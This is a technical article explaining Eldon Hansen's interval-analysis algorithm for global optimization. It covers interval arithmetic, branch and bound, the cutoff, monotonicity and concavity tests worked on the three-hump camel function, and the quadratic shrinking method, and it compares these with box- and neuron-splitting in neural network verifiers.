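# Hansen's box-deletion tests and interval Newton in global optimization, and their counterparts in neural network verifiers

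## Boxes, interval bounds and the two problems they solve

Global optimization is the search for the smallest value a function takes anywhere in a region, not just a value smaller than those nearby. Neural network verification, a younger field, aims to prove that a trained network behaves as required for every input in a region, for instance that no small change to an image changes the label a classifier gives it. Both require finding how low some function can go over infinitely many points, which can never be established by evaluating the function at individual points.

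The algorithm that Eldon Hansen published in *Global Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (1980) finds the global minimum of many smooth functions of several variables. It divides the search region into boxes, computes guaranteed bounds on the function and its first and second derivatives over each box, and uses these bounds to delete or shrink boxes. Some neural network verifiers also divide the input region into boxes, and a few also bound the network's derivatives, so several of Hansen's tests have counterparts in these verifiers. Whether a test remains valid for a network, and whether it reduces computation, depends on how verification differs from global optimization and how a network differs from a smooth function.

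### Interval arithmetic

A box is a product of closed intervals, one for each input variable. With one variable it is a segment, and with two it is a rectangle. The initial box is the whole region where we seek the minimum or where the property should hold.

Hansen describes a belief, common among optimization researchers of his day, that nobody could compute guaranteed bounds on a global minimum. A program samples a function at finitely many points, the argument went, and the function could dip anywhere in between. The argument overlooks that a computer can calculate with whole intervals. One puts an interval in place of each variable and follows the formula with these rules:

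- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

Division works the same way as long as the divisor does not contain zero. Evaluating a function this way gives an enclosure, an interval that is certain to contain every value the function takes on the box. On a computer, as Kearfott explains in *Interval Computations*, the program rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so rounding error can widen the enclosure but cannot make it miss a value.

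Enclosures are usually too wide. For example, 2x − x equals x, so its values on [0, 1] fill [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. The lower end, −1, would need x to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary on its own, so repeating a variable makes the enclosure less precise. Similarly, PyUncertainNumber's *Interval dependency* gives the example of x · x on [−1, 1], which evaluates to [−1, 1] although no square is negative. Rewriting an expression sometimes helps. *The basic properties of interval arithmetic its software realization and some applications* (1998) evaluates x/(1 − x) on [2, 3] and gets [−3, −1]. Written as 1/(1/x − 1), where x occurs once, the function gives its exact range, [−2, −3/2], but nobody can rewrite a network with thousands of neurons so that each input occurs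 once.

A smaller box always helps. On [0, ½] the expression 2x − x gives [−½, 1], and on [½, 1] it gives [0, 3/2]. Together these bounds cover [−½, 3/2], which overshoots the true range by half as much as before.

An enclosure of the gradient, the list of a function's partial derivatives, has one interval for each variable, which contains the corresponding partial derivative everywhere on the box. An enclosure of the Hessian, the matrix of second partial derivatives, is a matrix of such intervals. A stationary point of a smooth function is a point where the whole gradient is zero, so if at least one interval in the gradient enclosure excludes zero, the box contains no stationary point.

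Kearfott's example is f(x) = x(x − 1), whose range on [0, 1] is [−¼, 0]. Direct interval evaluation gives [−1, 0]. The derivative 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so by the mean value theorem f also lies in f(½) + [−1, 1] × [−½, ½] = [−¾, ¼]. Both intervals contain the range, so their intersection [−¾, 0] does too, and it is tighter than either.

### Branch and bound on boxes

Branch and bound is a search procedure that uses the fact that smaller boxes have tighter enclosures. The program keeps a list of boxes, starting with the initial one, and a cutoff value, which is the smallest function value it has found at any point so far. The global minimum cannot lie above this cutoff. The program takes a box from the list and computes a lower bound for the function on it. If the lower bound exceeds the cutoff, the box cannot contain a global minimum and the program discards it. Otherwise the program cuts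 the box in half, evaluates the function at the centre of each half, lowers the cutoff if either value is smaller, and adds both halves to the list. Hansen halves only the widest side, because halving every side would turn one box in n variables into 2ⁿ boxes, and halving a shorter side instead would produce long, narrow ones.

For x(x − 1) on [0, 1], evaluating the function at the centre gives a cutoff of −¼, which happens to be the true minimum. Even so, the first two rounds of halving discard nothing. The third round produces eight boxes of width ⅛. The function's lower bound exceeds −¼ on the two boxes at each end, so those four are discarded. The four in the middle remain, and their lower bounds, together with the cutoff, place the minimum between −5/16 and −¼.

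This simple method removes distant regions easily but is slow near the minimum. Kearfott writes in *Interval Analysis* (1998) that algorithms with only this cutoff test and bisection end with clusters of tiny boxes around each minimizer, and that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Derivatives remedy this. On [¾, 1], the derivative 2x − 1 lies in [½, 1], so f increases throughout and its lowest point there is the left end, which also belongs to the neighbouring box. One evaluation of the derivative therefore removes the box, which the cutoff test could not do because the lower bound on f there is exactly −¼.

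Bounds can also come from a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how steeply the function can change. The search then has almost the same structure, but Kearfott notes that finding a rigorous constant can take more human effort than the interval computation, and the resulting bounds are often weaker. Neither kind of bound guarantees a fast search. Hansen warned that his algorithm could be prohibitively slow on highly oscillatory functions, and he had not tried to prove that it always converges.

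### Optimization and verification

An optimizer in Hansen's sense has to return the minimum of f over the initial box and the point or points where f attains it, while a verifier has to return only a yes or a no.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) express verification as an optimization problem in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. To prove that a weighted sum c·y of a network's outputs y always exceeds b, they add a final layer that computes c·y − b. The property holds exactly when this single output is positive for every input in the initial box. The output, as a function of the input, is called the margin function. Properties with several conditions can be handled the same way, because several values are all positive exactly when the smallest is positive. For a classifier, the margin function is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the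 other labels.

A minimum over a box therefore decides both questions, but the threshold for discarding boxes changes during the search only in optimization. There it starts high and drops as the program finds better points, so a good point found early can eliminate many boxes. For verification, Bunel and colleagues set the upper bound to zero before the search begins, so the verifier discards a box as soon as its lower bound is positive, regardless of what the search has found elsewhere. Sampling a point with a positive margin eliminates no boxes, but a point with a negative margin is a counterexample and ends the search.

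The verifier also doesn't need to locate the minimum. Hansen allows for a similar case, in which a user who wants only the minimum value, to within a tolerance ε, can discard every part of a box where f exceeds the cutoff value minus ε. The algorithm then eventually deletes the entire initial box, and the empty list serves as the certificate. A successful verification also ends with an empty list.

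The amount of computation needed depends a good deal on how far the true minimum is from zero. On test networks that Bunel and colleagues built to study this, properties that held or failed by a wide margin were easy to decide, while those with a minimum close to zero were much harder for nearly every solver. When a property holds by a wide margin on a box, even a loose lower bound can be enough to prove it.

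### ReLU networks and their kinks

Hansen's algorithm requires a twice continuously differentiable function. Most networks in the verification literature do not meet this requirement because they alternate weighted sums with the function relu(z) = max(z, 0). A neuron with positive input passes it on and is called active, while one with negative input outputs zero and is called inactive. When the state of every neuron is fixed, the network reduces to one affine map, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. N neurons have up to 2ᴺ combinations of states (*Learning to Split*, 2025). The network is therefore continuous and piecewise linear, with kinks where the pieces meet.

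Inside a piece the gradient is constant, so every second derivative is zero. On a kink the gradient does not exist, and the usual substitute is the Clarke Jacobian. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) defines it as the convex hull of all limits of the derivatives at nearby points where the function is smooth. For a function with one output, the Clarke Jacobian is a set of gradients, and a point is stationary if this set contains zero.

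For example, |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) is a network with two neurons. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so its Clarke Jacobian at zero is the interval [−1, 1]. This interval contains zero, so the minimum of |x| at x = 0 is a stationary point in the extended sense.

Verifiers use a chain rule instead of computing this set from its definition. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) applies the rule one layer at a time, multiplying the weight matrices together with a diagonal matrix of neuron slopes between each consecutive pair. The slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. A neuron whose input can take either sign on the box is unstable, and its slope is in [0, 1]. For |x| on [−1, 2], both neurons are unstable, and the rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. On [1, 2], both are stable, and the rule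 gives exactly 1.

The chain rule yields a set that contains the Clarke Jacobian but may be larger. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls the rule crucial for proving such methods sound, and soundness needs only containment. The function relu(x) − relu(−x) shows how the set can be too large. It equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at zero the rule gives [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2]. As with 2x − x, the calculation treats related terms as independent, here two neurons that switch at the same point in opposite directions.

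Linear pieces can also be flat. The function relu(x) on [−1, 1] has its minimum, zero, at every point of [−1, 0], whereas Hansen assumed finitely many minimum points. This causes trouble for an optimizer that must locate the minimum, but not for a verifier.

### Minima on the boundary

A minimum in the interior of the initial box must be stationary because the box contains points on all sides of it, but a minimum on the boundary need not be. For example, on [0, 1] the function f(x) = x is smallest at 0, where its slope is 1. It would take lower values if the box extended below 0.

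A minimum can be non-stationary only on the boundary of the initial box. Bisection creates new faces inside that box, but the lowest point of a sub-box need not be a minimum of the whole problem if it lies on one of these faces, because the function may keep decreasing in the adjacent sub-box. A test that shows a sub-box has no stationary points therefore justifies discarding all of it except any points on the initial boundary.

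Hansen considered splitting the boundary off at the start. An n-dimensional box has 2n faces, each face has edges, and so on down to 2ⁿ corners. He judged this to be too many pieces in general and preferred to keep any boundary points that a derivative test could not rule out. Kearfott (1992), in *An Interval Branch and Bound Algorithm for Bound Constrained Optimization Problems*, does separate the faces, one coordinate at a time during the search. Fixing one variable on each face reduces the overestimation there. Kearfott remarks that solvers that look for all roots of a system of equations do not have this problem, since they can treat a root on the boundary like any other root.

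Sometimes the boundary only limits the search to a region that is known to contain the solution. Hansen allows boundary points to be deleted if the user knows in advance that the minimum is stationary. Kearfott's 1998 article likewise distinguishes search limits from true constraints. In verification, the limits are always true constraints. If the property covers changes of up to ε in each pixel, it must also hold for an image with a change of exactly ε.

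The minimum over a box often lies at a boundary point where the gradient is nonzero. The running example of Bunel and colleagues is a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−2, 2] and output y = −relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(−x₁ − x₂), which equals −|x₁ + x₂|. The property is y > −5, so the margin function is 5 − |x₁ + x₂|. Its minimum is 1, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the gradient is nonzero at both. The stationary points all lie on the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0, where the margin is largest.

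### Cutting inputs or cutting neurons

The same example shows the two ways verifiers split a problem. On the initial box, interval arithmetic puts x₁ + x₂ in [−4, 4] and each neuron's output in [0, 4], so the lower bound on the margin is 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, which is too low to prove the property. Input bisection cuts the box along one input variable. Halving x₁ raises the bound to −1 on both halves. Halving x₂ as well gives four squares with a bound of 1 on each, which proves the property after seven boxes in total.

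Splitting on a neuron means treating its active and inactive cases separately. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first neuron is active and the second outputs zero, so the margin is 5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 1. The other case is symmetric, so two subproblems suffice. But the split divides the square along its diagonal into two triangles. In general, the region after a neuron split is no longer a box, so a test stated in terms of a box's faces does not directly apply.

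A better bound can make either kind of split unnecessary. On [−4, 4], relu(z) lies below the line (z + 4)/2. When this linear bound is used for both neurons, the two z terms cancel, and the margin is at least 1 on the undivided box. Bunel and colleagues use linear bounds of this type, taken from an earlier verifier called Planet.

Input bisection suits networks with few inputs. The standard example is ACAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Halving every input once yields 32 boxes for ACAS but would yield 2⁷⁸⁴ for the MNIST data set, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) cites this exponential growth as the reason many later verifiers split on neurons. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare,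 Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) likewise splits inputs for ACAS and neurons for MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR10.

The experiments behind the rule fit it only loosely. With an hour for each property, Bunel and colleagues' best input-bisecting method decided 98.40% of 188 ACAS properties, while Reluplex, an older verifier that splits on neurons, decided 79.26% with two hours. The choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons explains little of that gap, because two of their own variants, one cutting the longest input side and the other cutting neurons, performed almost alike on ACAS. On the easier properties of a reduced MNIST network, four neuron-splitting methods solved nothing in 100 seconds, and input bisection solved a few. Neuron splitting worked there when it picked neurons with a well-chosen score that was quick to compute. On synthetic networks with only 5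 to 25 inputs but strongly correlated neurons within each layer, the input-bisecting methods came last.

Both kinds of split remain in use. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes branch and bound only as splitting on unstable neurons, whereas *Closing the Loop* (2026), on feedback systems that contain neural networks, lists rules for choosing which input or which neuron to split. Its simplest input rule is to bisect the widest side of the box, as Hansen did.

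## Hansen's three deletion tests, worked on the three-hump camel function

### From ranges to minima

Hansen's algorithm grew out of work on the narrower task of bounding a function's smallest and largest values over a box. Madsen and Skelboe, in *The Early Days of Interval Global Optimization*, trace that work to Ramon Moore's 1962 Stanford technical report and credit his 1966 book with making it widely known. Moore cut every side of the box into N equal parts, evaluated the function on each of the Nⁿ small boxes and took the union of the results. The overestimate of the range shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so halving it takes 2ⁿ times as many evaluations, or 1,024 times as many for ten variables.

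Stig Skelboe avoided most of this work in 1974. To find the lower end of the range, he sorted the boxes by lower bound and split only the one with the lowest, since that box alone determines the current bound. Finding the upper end took a second search. According to Mohd's *Global Optimization Using Interval Arithmetic* (1987), Skelboe's program could handle functions of up to 30 variables. Moore visited Copenhagen in 1975 and in 1976 published a method that combined Skelboe's search with monotonicity tests and an interval version of Newton's method. His book had already proposed the tests and Newton's method as ways to reduce a box before splitting it.

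Madsen and Skelboe regard Moore's 1976 paper as describing a method for global optimization, though the paper did not use that phrase. Hansen remarks that Moore's method would bound the minimum value of a rational function, which Moore had not noted. He adds that his own method is more efficient and also bounds the points where the minimum occurs. As far as Madsen and Skelboe know, the phrase "global optimization" first appeared in 1979, in a paper by Skelboe on electrical circuits and one by Hansen on functions of a single variable.

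That one-variable paper contains much of the later algorithm. According to Mohd's outline, its method deletes intervals where the function exceeds the best value found so far and intervals where the second derivative is negative, and it shrinks the rest with interval Newton and a quadratic bound. The 1980 paper extends the method to several variables and lists monotonicity as one of its four parts.

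### The order of the steps

Hansen first evaluates f at the centre of the initial box, which gives the first cutoff value. The program then repeats the following steps until it has no boxes left or only sufficiently small ones.

1. Take the box that has been on the list longest.
2. Apply the monotonicity test.
3. Apply the concavity test.
4. Shrink what remains with the quadratic method and interval Newton, which can remove part of a box.
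5. If step 4 has cut a gap out of the box, split it there. Otherwise, if the box is still more than about three quarters as wide as before, halve its widest side.
6. Evaluate f at the centre of each resulting box, lower the cutoff value if possible, and return the boxes to the list.

In his paper, Hansen uses the cutoff value mainly in the quadratic method, so the midpoint cutoff test is not a separate step here. He mentions only in passing, when discussing how the program should stop, that a whole box can be deleted if its lower bound exceeds the cutoff.

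Later versions make the cutoff test a separate step. Ratz (1992), in *An Inclusion Algorithm for Global Optimization in a Portable PASCAL-XSC Implementation*, follows Hansen closely but applies the cutoff test between the monotonicity and concavity tests. His program then repeats the monotonicity and cutoff tests on the boxes that interval Newton returns. Kearfott, in *A Review of Techniques in the Verified Solution of Constrained Global Optimization*, puts the cutoff test first. Each test is safe whatever ran before it, so the order cannot make the result wrong, but it does affect the running time. Enclosing f usually takes less computation than enclosing its n first derivatives, and enclosing the full matrix of second derivatives takes more still.

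The choice of the next box also affects the running time. Hansen's 1980 algorithm takes the oldest box, while Ratz takes the one with the smallest lower bound. Kearfott reports that Hansen's actual codes also took the box with the smallest lower bound, and that Hansen and his colleague Walster found this much better than taking the widest box first.

### The example function

Hansen illustrates the algorithm on the three-hump camel function:

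f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁² − 1.05x₁⁴ + x₁⁶/6 − x₁x₂ + x₂²

Its derivatives are

- ∂f/∂x₁ = 4x₁ − 4.2x₁³ + x₁⁵ − x₂
- ∂f/∂x₂ = 2x₂ − x₁
- ∂²f/∂x₁² = 4 − 12.6x₁² + 5x₁⁴
- ∂²f/∂x₂² = 2
- ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ = −1.

The global minimum is 0, at the origin. To see this without a computer, complete the square in x₂:

f = x₁²(1.75 − 1.05x₁² + x₁⁴/6) + (x₂ − x₁/2)²

The bracket after x₁² is a quadratic in x₁² with a negative discriminant, so it is always positive. Both parts of the sum are therefore nonnegative, and they are zero together only at the origin.

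The function has four other stationary points. Two are local minima near (1.75, 0.87) and (−1.75, −0.87), where f is about 0.30. The other two are saddle points near (1.07, 0.535) and (−1.07, −0.535), where f is about 0.88. At a saddle point the function rises in some directions and falls in others.

These four points show why one test is not enough. The monotonicity test cannot delete a box around any of them, because the gradient is zero there. The concavity test can delete small boxes around the two saddle points but not around the local minima, where the function curves upwards. Only the cutoff value can eliminate the local minima, and only after the program has found a point where f is below 0.30.

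### The midpoint cutoff test

This is the test from basic branch and bound, which discards a box if the lower bound of f on it exceeds the cutoff value. The global minimum can't be greater than a value f is known to take. This is true wherever the box lies and doesn't involve derivatives, so the test needs no exception for the boundary of the initial box.

The inequality must be strict if the user wants every minimum point, since a box whose lower bound equals the cutoff may contain another one. Rounding errors could also make the cutoff too low, so Hansen evaluates f at a point in interval arithmetic and uses the upper end of the result. With five significant digits, for instance, the result at (0.5, 0.5) is [0.43697, 0.43699], so the program may use 0.43699 as a cutoff but not 0.43697.

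Kearfott explains that "midpoint" refers to the point where the program usually evaluates f. Ratz uses the centre of the box with the smallest lower bound, but notes that any point in that box would do. Mohd describes a more limited version from 1979, by Ichida and Fujii, which cuts a box in two and compares each half only with the value at the centre of the other half. Hansen's cutoff applies to the whole list of boxes, so a low value of f found in one part of the search region can eliminate boxes in another.

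This example starts from the box [−2, 4] × [−2, 4], which Hansen used for his first run. Its centre is (1, 1), so the first cutoff value is f(1, 1) ≈ 1.117. On the sub-box [0, 1] × [2, 3], bounding each term of f separately shows that x₂² is at least 4, −x₁x₂ is at least −3, −1.05x₁⁴ is at least −1.05, and the other two terms are at least 0. These add up to a lower bound of −0.05. No cutoff can fall below the global minimum of 0, so this bound will never delete the sub-box, even though the smallest value of f on it is about 3.117.

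After bisection, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 2.43 on the left half, [0, 0.5] × [2, 3], so the program discards that half immediately. The lower bound on the right half is about 0.45, so it stays on the list until the cutoff drops below that, for instance to the 0.2 that Hansen assumes later in his example.

Rewriting the function can avoid the bisection. In the form with the completed square, x₂ − x₁/2 lies between 1.5 and 3, so its square is at least 2.25. The only term that can be negative is −1.05x₁⁴, so the lower bound on the undivided box is 2.25 − 1.05 = 1.2, just above the first cutoff. Matematički praktikum's *Intervalna analiza*, a set of Croatian course notes on Hansen's one-variable method, has a simpler example of the same effect. With a cutoff of −3, the function x⁴ − 4x² has the enclosure [−20, 65] on [2, 3], which extends below the cutoff, so the test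 can't delete the interval. Rewriting the function as (x² − 2)² − 4 gives the enclosure [0, 45], which is entirely above the cutoff, so the interval is deleted.

### The monotonicity test

The monotonicity test uses enclosures of the first derivatives. If ∂f/∂xᵢ is positive everywhere on a box, f increases with xᵢ, so its lowest point on the box lies on the face where xᵢ is smallest. If the derivative is negative everywhere, the lowest point is on the opposite face. The program can therefore discard everything except that face, and often the face as well.

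Suppose that ∂f/∂xᵢ is positive on the sub-box and that a point y in the sub-box is a global minimum over the initial box. Decreasing yᵢ slightly lowers f, even if the new point is outside the sub-box, because the derivative is continuous and stays positive a little way beyond it. The new point must therefore be outside the initial box, or y would not be a global minimum. So yᵢ is at the lower end of the initial box's range for xᵢ, and the program needs to keep the sub-box's lower face in xᵢ only if it lies on the corresponding face of the initial box.

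The monotonicity test easily deletes the sub-box [0, 1] × [2, 3], which needed a bisection or a rewritten formula in the cutoff test. The derivative ∂f/∂x₂ = 2x₂ − x₁ lies in [4, 6] − [0, 1] = [3, 6], so f increases with x₂. If the face x₂ = 2 is inside the initial box, as it is for [−2, 4] × [−2, 4], the test deletes the whole sub-box. The enclosure of ∂f/∂x₁ is [−7.2, 3], which contains zero, but the test needs only one derivative with a definite sign.

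Hansen's boundary rule is more cautious than this proof requires. He keeps the face if it contains any boundary points of the initial box, even at the face's edges. Suppose the initial box also has the range [0, 1] for x₁ and extends below x₂ = 2. The end points (0, 2) and (1, 2) are then on the boundary of the initial box, so Hansen keeps them. He adds that in higher dimensions it might be simpler to keep the entire face. But decreasing x₂ from either end point lowers f without leaving the initial box, so neither can be the minimum. Ratz compares only the lower or upper ends of the range of the variable whose derivative has a definite sign, so his program would discard both points.

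The rule is different when the enclosure of the derivative has zero as an endpoint. In Hansen's example, the sub-box [2, 3] × [0, 1], the derivative 2x₂ − x₁ lies in [0, 2] − [2, 3] = [−3, 0]. The function never increases with x₂ there, so the face x₂ = 1 contains a lowest point of the sub-box, and the program replaces the box with [2, 3] × {1}. It has to keep this face even if the face is inside the initial box, because the derivative could be zero on it, as it is here at the corner (2, 1), and increasing x₂ further might then not lower the function.

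The remaining face is a segment, so f depends only on x₁ there. In n dimensions, each such reduction removes one variable, and removing all of them leaves a single point. Hansen's program evaluates f at that point and discards the point if the value exceeds the cutoff. Otherwise it lowers the cutoff to this value and stores the point.

The program could have deleted [2, 3] × [0, 1] entirely with a better evaluation of the other derivative. Hansen's enclosure of ∂f/∂x₁ is [−74.4, 221.4], which comes from evaluating each term separately. In nested form, the derivative is

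x₁(4 + x₁²(x₁² − 4.2)) − x₂

On this box, x₁² − 4.2 lies in [−0.2, 4.8]. Multiplying by x₁² in [4, 9] gives [−1.8, 43.2], adding 4 gives [2.2, 47.2], and multiplying by x₁ in [2, 3] gives [4.4, 141.6]. Subtracting x₂ gives [3.4, 141.6] as the enclosure of ∂f/∂x₁. So f is strictly increasing in x₁, and the program can delete the whole box if the face x₁ = 2 is inside the initial box. Whether it deletes the box or keeps a segment for further work depends on how the derivative is written.

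The coordinate-by-coordinate argument amounts to the first-order conditions for a minimum on a box. Each partial derivative must be zero, except that it may also be positive if the variable is at its lower limit, or negative if the variable is at its upper limit. *Interval Tests and Contractors Based on Optimality Conditions for Bound-Constrained Global Optimization* uses these conditions to shrink boxes at the boundary and shows that the resulting method subsumes the classical monotonicity test.

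### The concavity test

The concavity test applies to a box on which one diagonal second derivative, ∂²f/∂xᵢ², is negative throughout. The program discards the interior of such a box and keeps at most some of its boundary. Hansen calls this a test for convexity, and later authors often call it the nonconvexity test. The name "concavity" slightly overstates the condition, since the function has to curve downwards along only one axis. The camel function curves upwards in the x₂ direction everywhere, because ∂²f/∂x₂² is always 2.

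Hansen proves the test safe through the Hessian. If a diagonal entry is negative throughout the box, the matrix is not positive definite, meaning that f does not curve upwards in every direction. So f is not convex and has no stationary minimum in the box. One can also argue more directly by varying only xᵢ. Suppose y is a global minimum in the box and yᵢ is not at either end of the initial box's range for xᵢ. Then xᵢ can move slightly in both directions without leaving the initial box, so the slope of f along xᵢ must be zero at y and the second derivative cannot be negative. But the second derivative is negative there, so y is not a minimum.

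The test requires a strictly negative second derivative. The function x⁴ has its minimum at 0, where its second derivative is 0, so a program that also discarded boxes with a zero second derivative could miss the minimum.

Hansen's example is any box whose range for x₁ is [1, 1.1]. He reports that ∂²f/∂x₁² lies in [−5.196, −2.55]. Because the formula does not contain x₂, this holds for every range of x₂. He doesn't say how he obtained the interval, but term-by-term evaluation gives a different one. On [1, 1.1], x₁² lies in [1, 1.21] and x₁⁴ in [1, 1.4641], so

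4 − 12.6[1, 1.21] + 5[1, 1.4641] ≈ [−6.25, −1.28]

Hansen's figures come from the nested form 4 + x₁²(5x₁² − 12.6). The bracketed factor lies in [5, 6.05] − 12.6 = [−7.6, −6.55]. Multiplying it by x₁², which lies in [1, 1.21], gives [−9.196, −6.55], and adding 4 gives exactly [−5.196, −2.55]. The true range is narrower still, about [−3.93, −3.6].

Both enclosures are negative, so either form would delete the box here. On the slightly wider range x₁ in [1, 1.2], only the nested form would. It gives about [−6.94, −1.4], while term-by-term evaluation gives about [−9.14, 1.77], which contains zero.

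This deletion matters because a saddle point lies at x₁ ≈ 1.07. The monotonicity test cannot remove a box around it, however small, and the cutoff test can do so only after the program has found a function value below 0.88. The concavity test does not require such a value, but it cannot delete a box that lies entirely outside two strips, because the second derivative is negative only there. One strip runs from about x₁ = 0.61 to 1.47, and the other is its mirror image on the negative side.

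#### What remains at the boundary

When the concavity test succeeds, Hansen keeps the smallest box containing all the points of the sub-box that lie on the initial box's boundary. If that box is the whole sub-box, the test would remove nothing, so the program skips it. Mohd works out that this happens when the sub-box shares two or more faces with the initial box, because the smallest box containing two of its faces is the sub-box itself. A sub-box that shares exactly one face shrinks to that face, and one that shares none can be deleted.

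This rule exempts a larger share of boxes from the concavity test as the number of variables grows. If a program cuts every side of a five-dimensional initial box into four equal parts, 832 of the resulting 1,024 boxes have at least two faces on the boundary of the initial box, so Hansen's rule exempts them from the test.

Ratz again looks at one variable at a time. If ∂²f/∂xᵢ² is negative, his program keeps only whichever of the two faces perpendicular to the xᵢ axis lie on the boundary of the initial box, which may be both, one or neither. The single-line proof shows why this is safe. Hansen's rule would keep all of the strip [1, 1.1] × [−2, 4] in his initial box, because the strip's top and bottom faces lie on the boundary of that box. Ratz's rule discards the whole strip, because x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 1.1 are both strictly inside [−2, 4].

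#### Cost, and a sharper test

The concavity test requires extra computation because it can't reuse most of the second derivatives from Hansen's shrinking steps. Those steps use a Taylor expansion in which some variables take fixed values instead of intervals, to tighten the enclosures. The concavity test needs every variable to range over its whole interval, so the program has to recompute almost all the diagonal entries. It can avoid some of this work by remembering boxes on which every diagonal enclosure is non-negative, since the test cannot succeed on any part of such a box.

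On [2, 3] × [0, 1], Hansen evaluates ∂²f/∂x₁² term by term this time and reports the enclosure [−29.4, 358.6]. This interval contains zero, so the program would have to repeat the test on every smaller box inside this one. The nested form gives the exact range, [33.6, 295.6], which is entirely positive, so the program could skip the test on those smaller boxes.

The test also checks only the diagonal of the Hessian, and a function can curve upwards along every axis but downwards in another direction. For x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂², both diagonal second derivatives are 2 everywhere, yet on the line x₂ = −x₁ the function equals −2x₁². The concavity test will therefore never eliminate the saddle point at the origin. Kearfott accordingly calls better techniques for checking non-convexity desirable, and describes the sign check on the diagonal as a condition that programs can use at present.

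He also cites a theorem by Shi that would give a sharper test. If no matrix in the Hessian enclosure is singular, all the symmetric matrices in it have the same number of negative eigenvalues, so the program would have to count them for only one matrix, such as the midpoint. A single negative eigenvalue means that the function curves downwards in some direction.

On the camel function the improvement would be small. The determinant of its Hessian is 2 · ∂²f/∂x₁² − 1, which is negative whenever ∂²f/∂x₁² is less than ½. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with a negative determinant has exactly one negative eigenvalue, so no such point can be a minimum. For x₁ in [1.47, 1.48], the nested form puts ∂²f/∂x₁² between about 0.07 and 0.44. The diagonal test cannot delete this box, but the sharper test would, because the determinant is negative throughout. The sharper test could delete boxes with x₁ between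 about 0.56 and 1.48, while the diagonal test can delete only those between about 0.61 and 1.47.

### Hansen's runs

Hansen reports two runs on this function, which he presents as typical of the two- and three-dimensional problems he had tried. In both, he assumed the global minimum was in the interior of the initial box, so the program could skip the boundary rules and, he says, run faster. The assumption is correct for the camel function, but the step counts don't measure how much work handling the boundary would add.

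The first run started from [−2, 4] × [−2, 4], which contains all five stationary points, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. After eight steps the list contained six boxes, and the ninth step eliminated one of them entirely. One box was left after 15 steps, and one more step made it small enough. The final bounds on the minimum value were −1.24 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.12 × 10⁻¹⁰, much tighter than Hansen had asked for. He attributes this to the rapid convergence of interval Newton and to the fact that a small error in the position of a minimum causes a far smaller error in its value.

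For the second run, Hansen used an initial box of width 2 × 10⁶, and the program finished in 46 steps. The search area had grown by a factor of about 10¹¹, but the number of steps had less than tripled. Hansen concludes that a user who doesn't know where the minimum is can choose a very large box to be safe, though he says only that the running time "need not" increase drastically. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one smooth function of two variables.

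The three deletion tests alone cannot explain these step counts. Bisection needs 16 halvings to reduce a side of length 6 to less than 10⁻⁴, so it needs 32 for two sides, even if the program never processes a box without the minimum. Hansen needed only 16 steps in total. From the larger box, bisection would need at least 70 halvings, whereas he needed 46 steps. Deleting whole boxes does not shrink the box around the minimum, so much of its shrinking must have come from the quadratic method and interval Newton.

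## Hansen's two shrinking steps: the quadratic method and interval Newton

Besides bisection, Hansen's algorithm has two ways to narrow a box that survives the deletion tests. The quadratic method removes points where the function must exceed the cutoff value, and the interval Newton step removes points where the gradient cannot be zero.

### The quadratic method

Let x be the centre of a box, y any point in the box, and t = y − x. Taylor's theorem gives

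f(y) = f(x) + tᵀg(x) + ½ tᵀHt

where g(x) is the gradient at the centre and H is a matrix of second derivatives at unknown points of the box. The program does not need to know these points, because an enclosure of the second derivatives covers all of them. If v is the cutoff value, y can be a global minimum only if f(y) ≤ v. So the program needs to keep only the points where

f(x) + tᵀg(x) + ½ tᵀHt ≤ v

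for at least one matrix H in the enclosure.

These points rarely form a box, so Hansen solves for one coordinate at a time and lets the others range over their whole intervals. With two variables the condition is

f(x) − v + g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ + ½h₁₁t₁² + h₁₂t₁t₂ + ½h₂₂t₂² ≤ 0.

To shrink the box in the x₁ direction, the program replaces t₂ by its interval T₂ and collects the powers of t₁. The result is A + Bt₁ + Ct₁² ≤ 0, whose coefficients are intervals:

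- A = f(x) − v + g₂T₂ + ½h₂₂T₂²
- B = g₁ + h₁₂T₂
- C = ½h₁₁

The program may delete a value of t₁ only if the left side is positive for every choice of numbers from A, B and C. The left side is smallest at the lower ends of A and C, and at the lower end of B where t₁ is positive or the upper end where t₁ is negative. The test therefore only requires finding the roots of two ordinary parabolas, one for each side of the centre.

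The lower end of C determines what the program can delete. If it is positive, the parabolas curve upwards, and the surviving values normally form one interval between the outermost roots. If it is negative, the parabolas curve downwards and are positive only between their roots, so the program deletes a stretch in the middle and leaves two pieces. The program rounds the roots so as to keep the larger set.

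After the program shortens the interval for one coordinate, it uses the shorter interval when it solves for the next. It could also get tighter bounds on the second derivatives by recomputing them on the smaller box, but Hansen judges that the improvement doesn't justify the extra evaluations, so the program waits until it next takes the box off the list.

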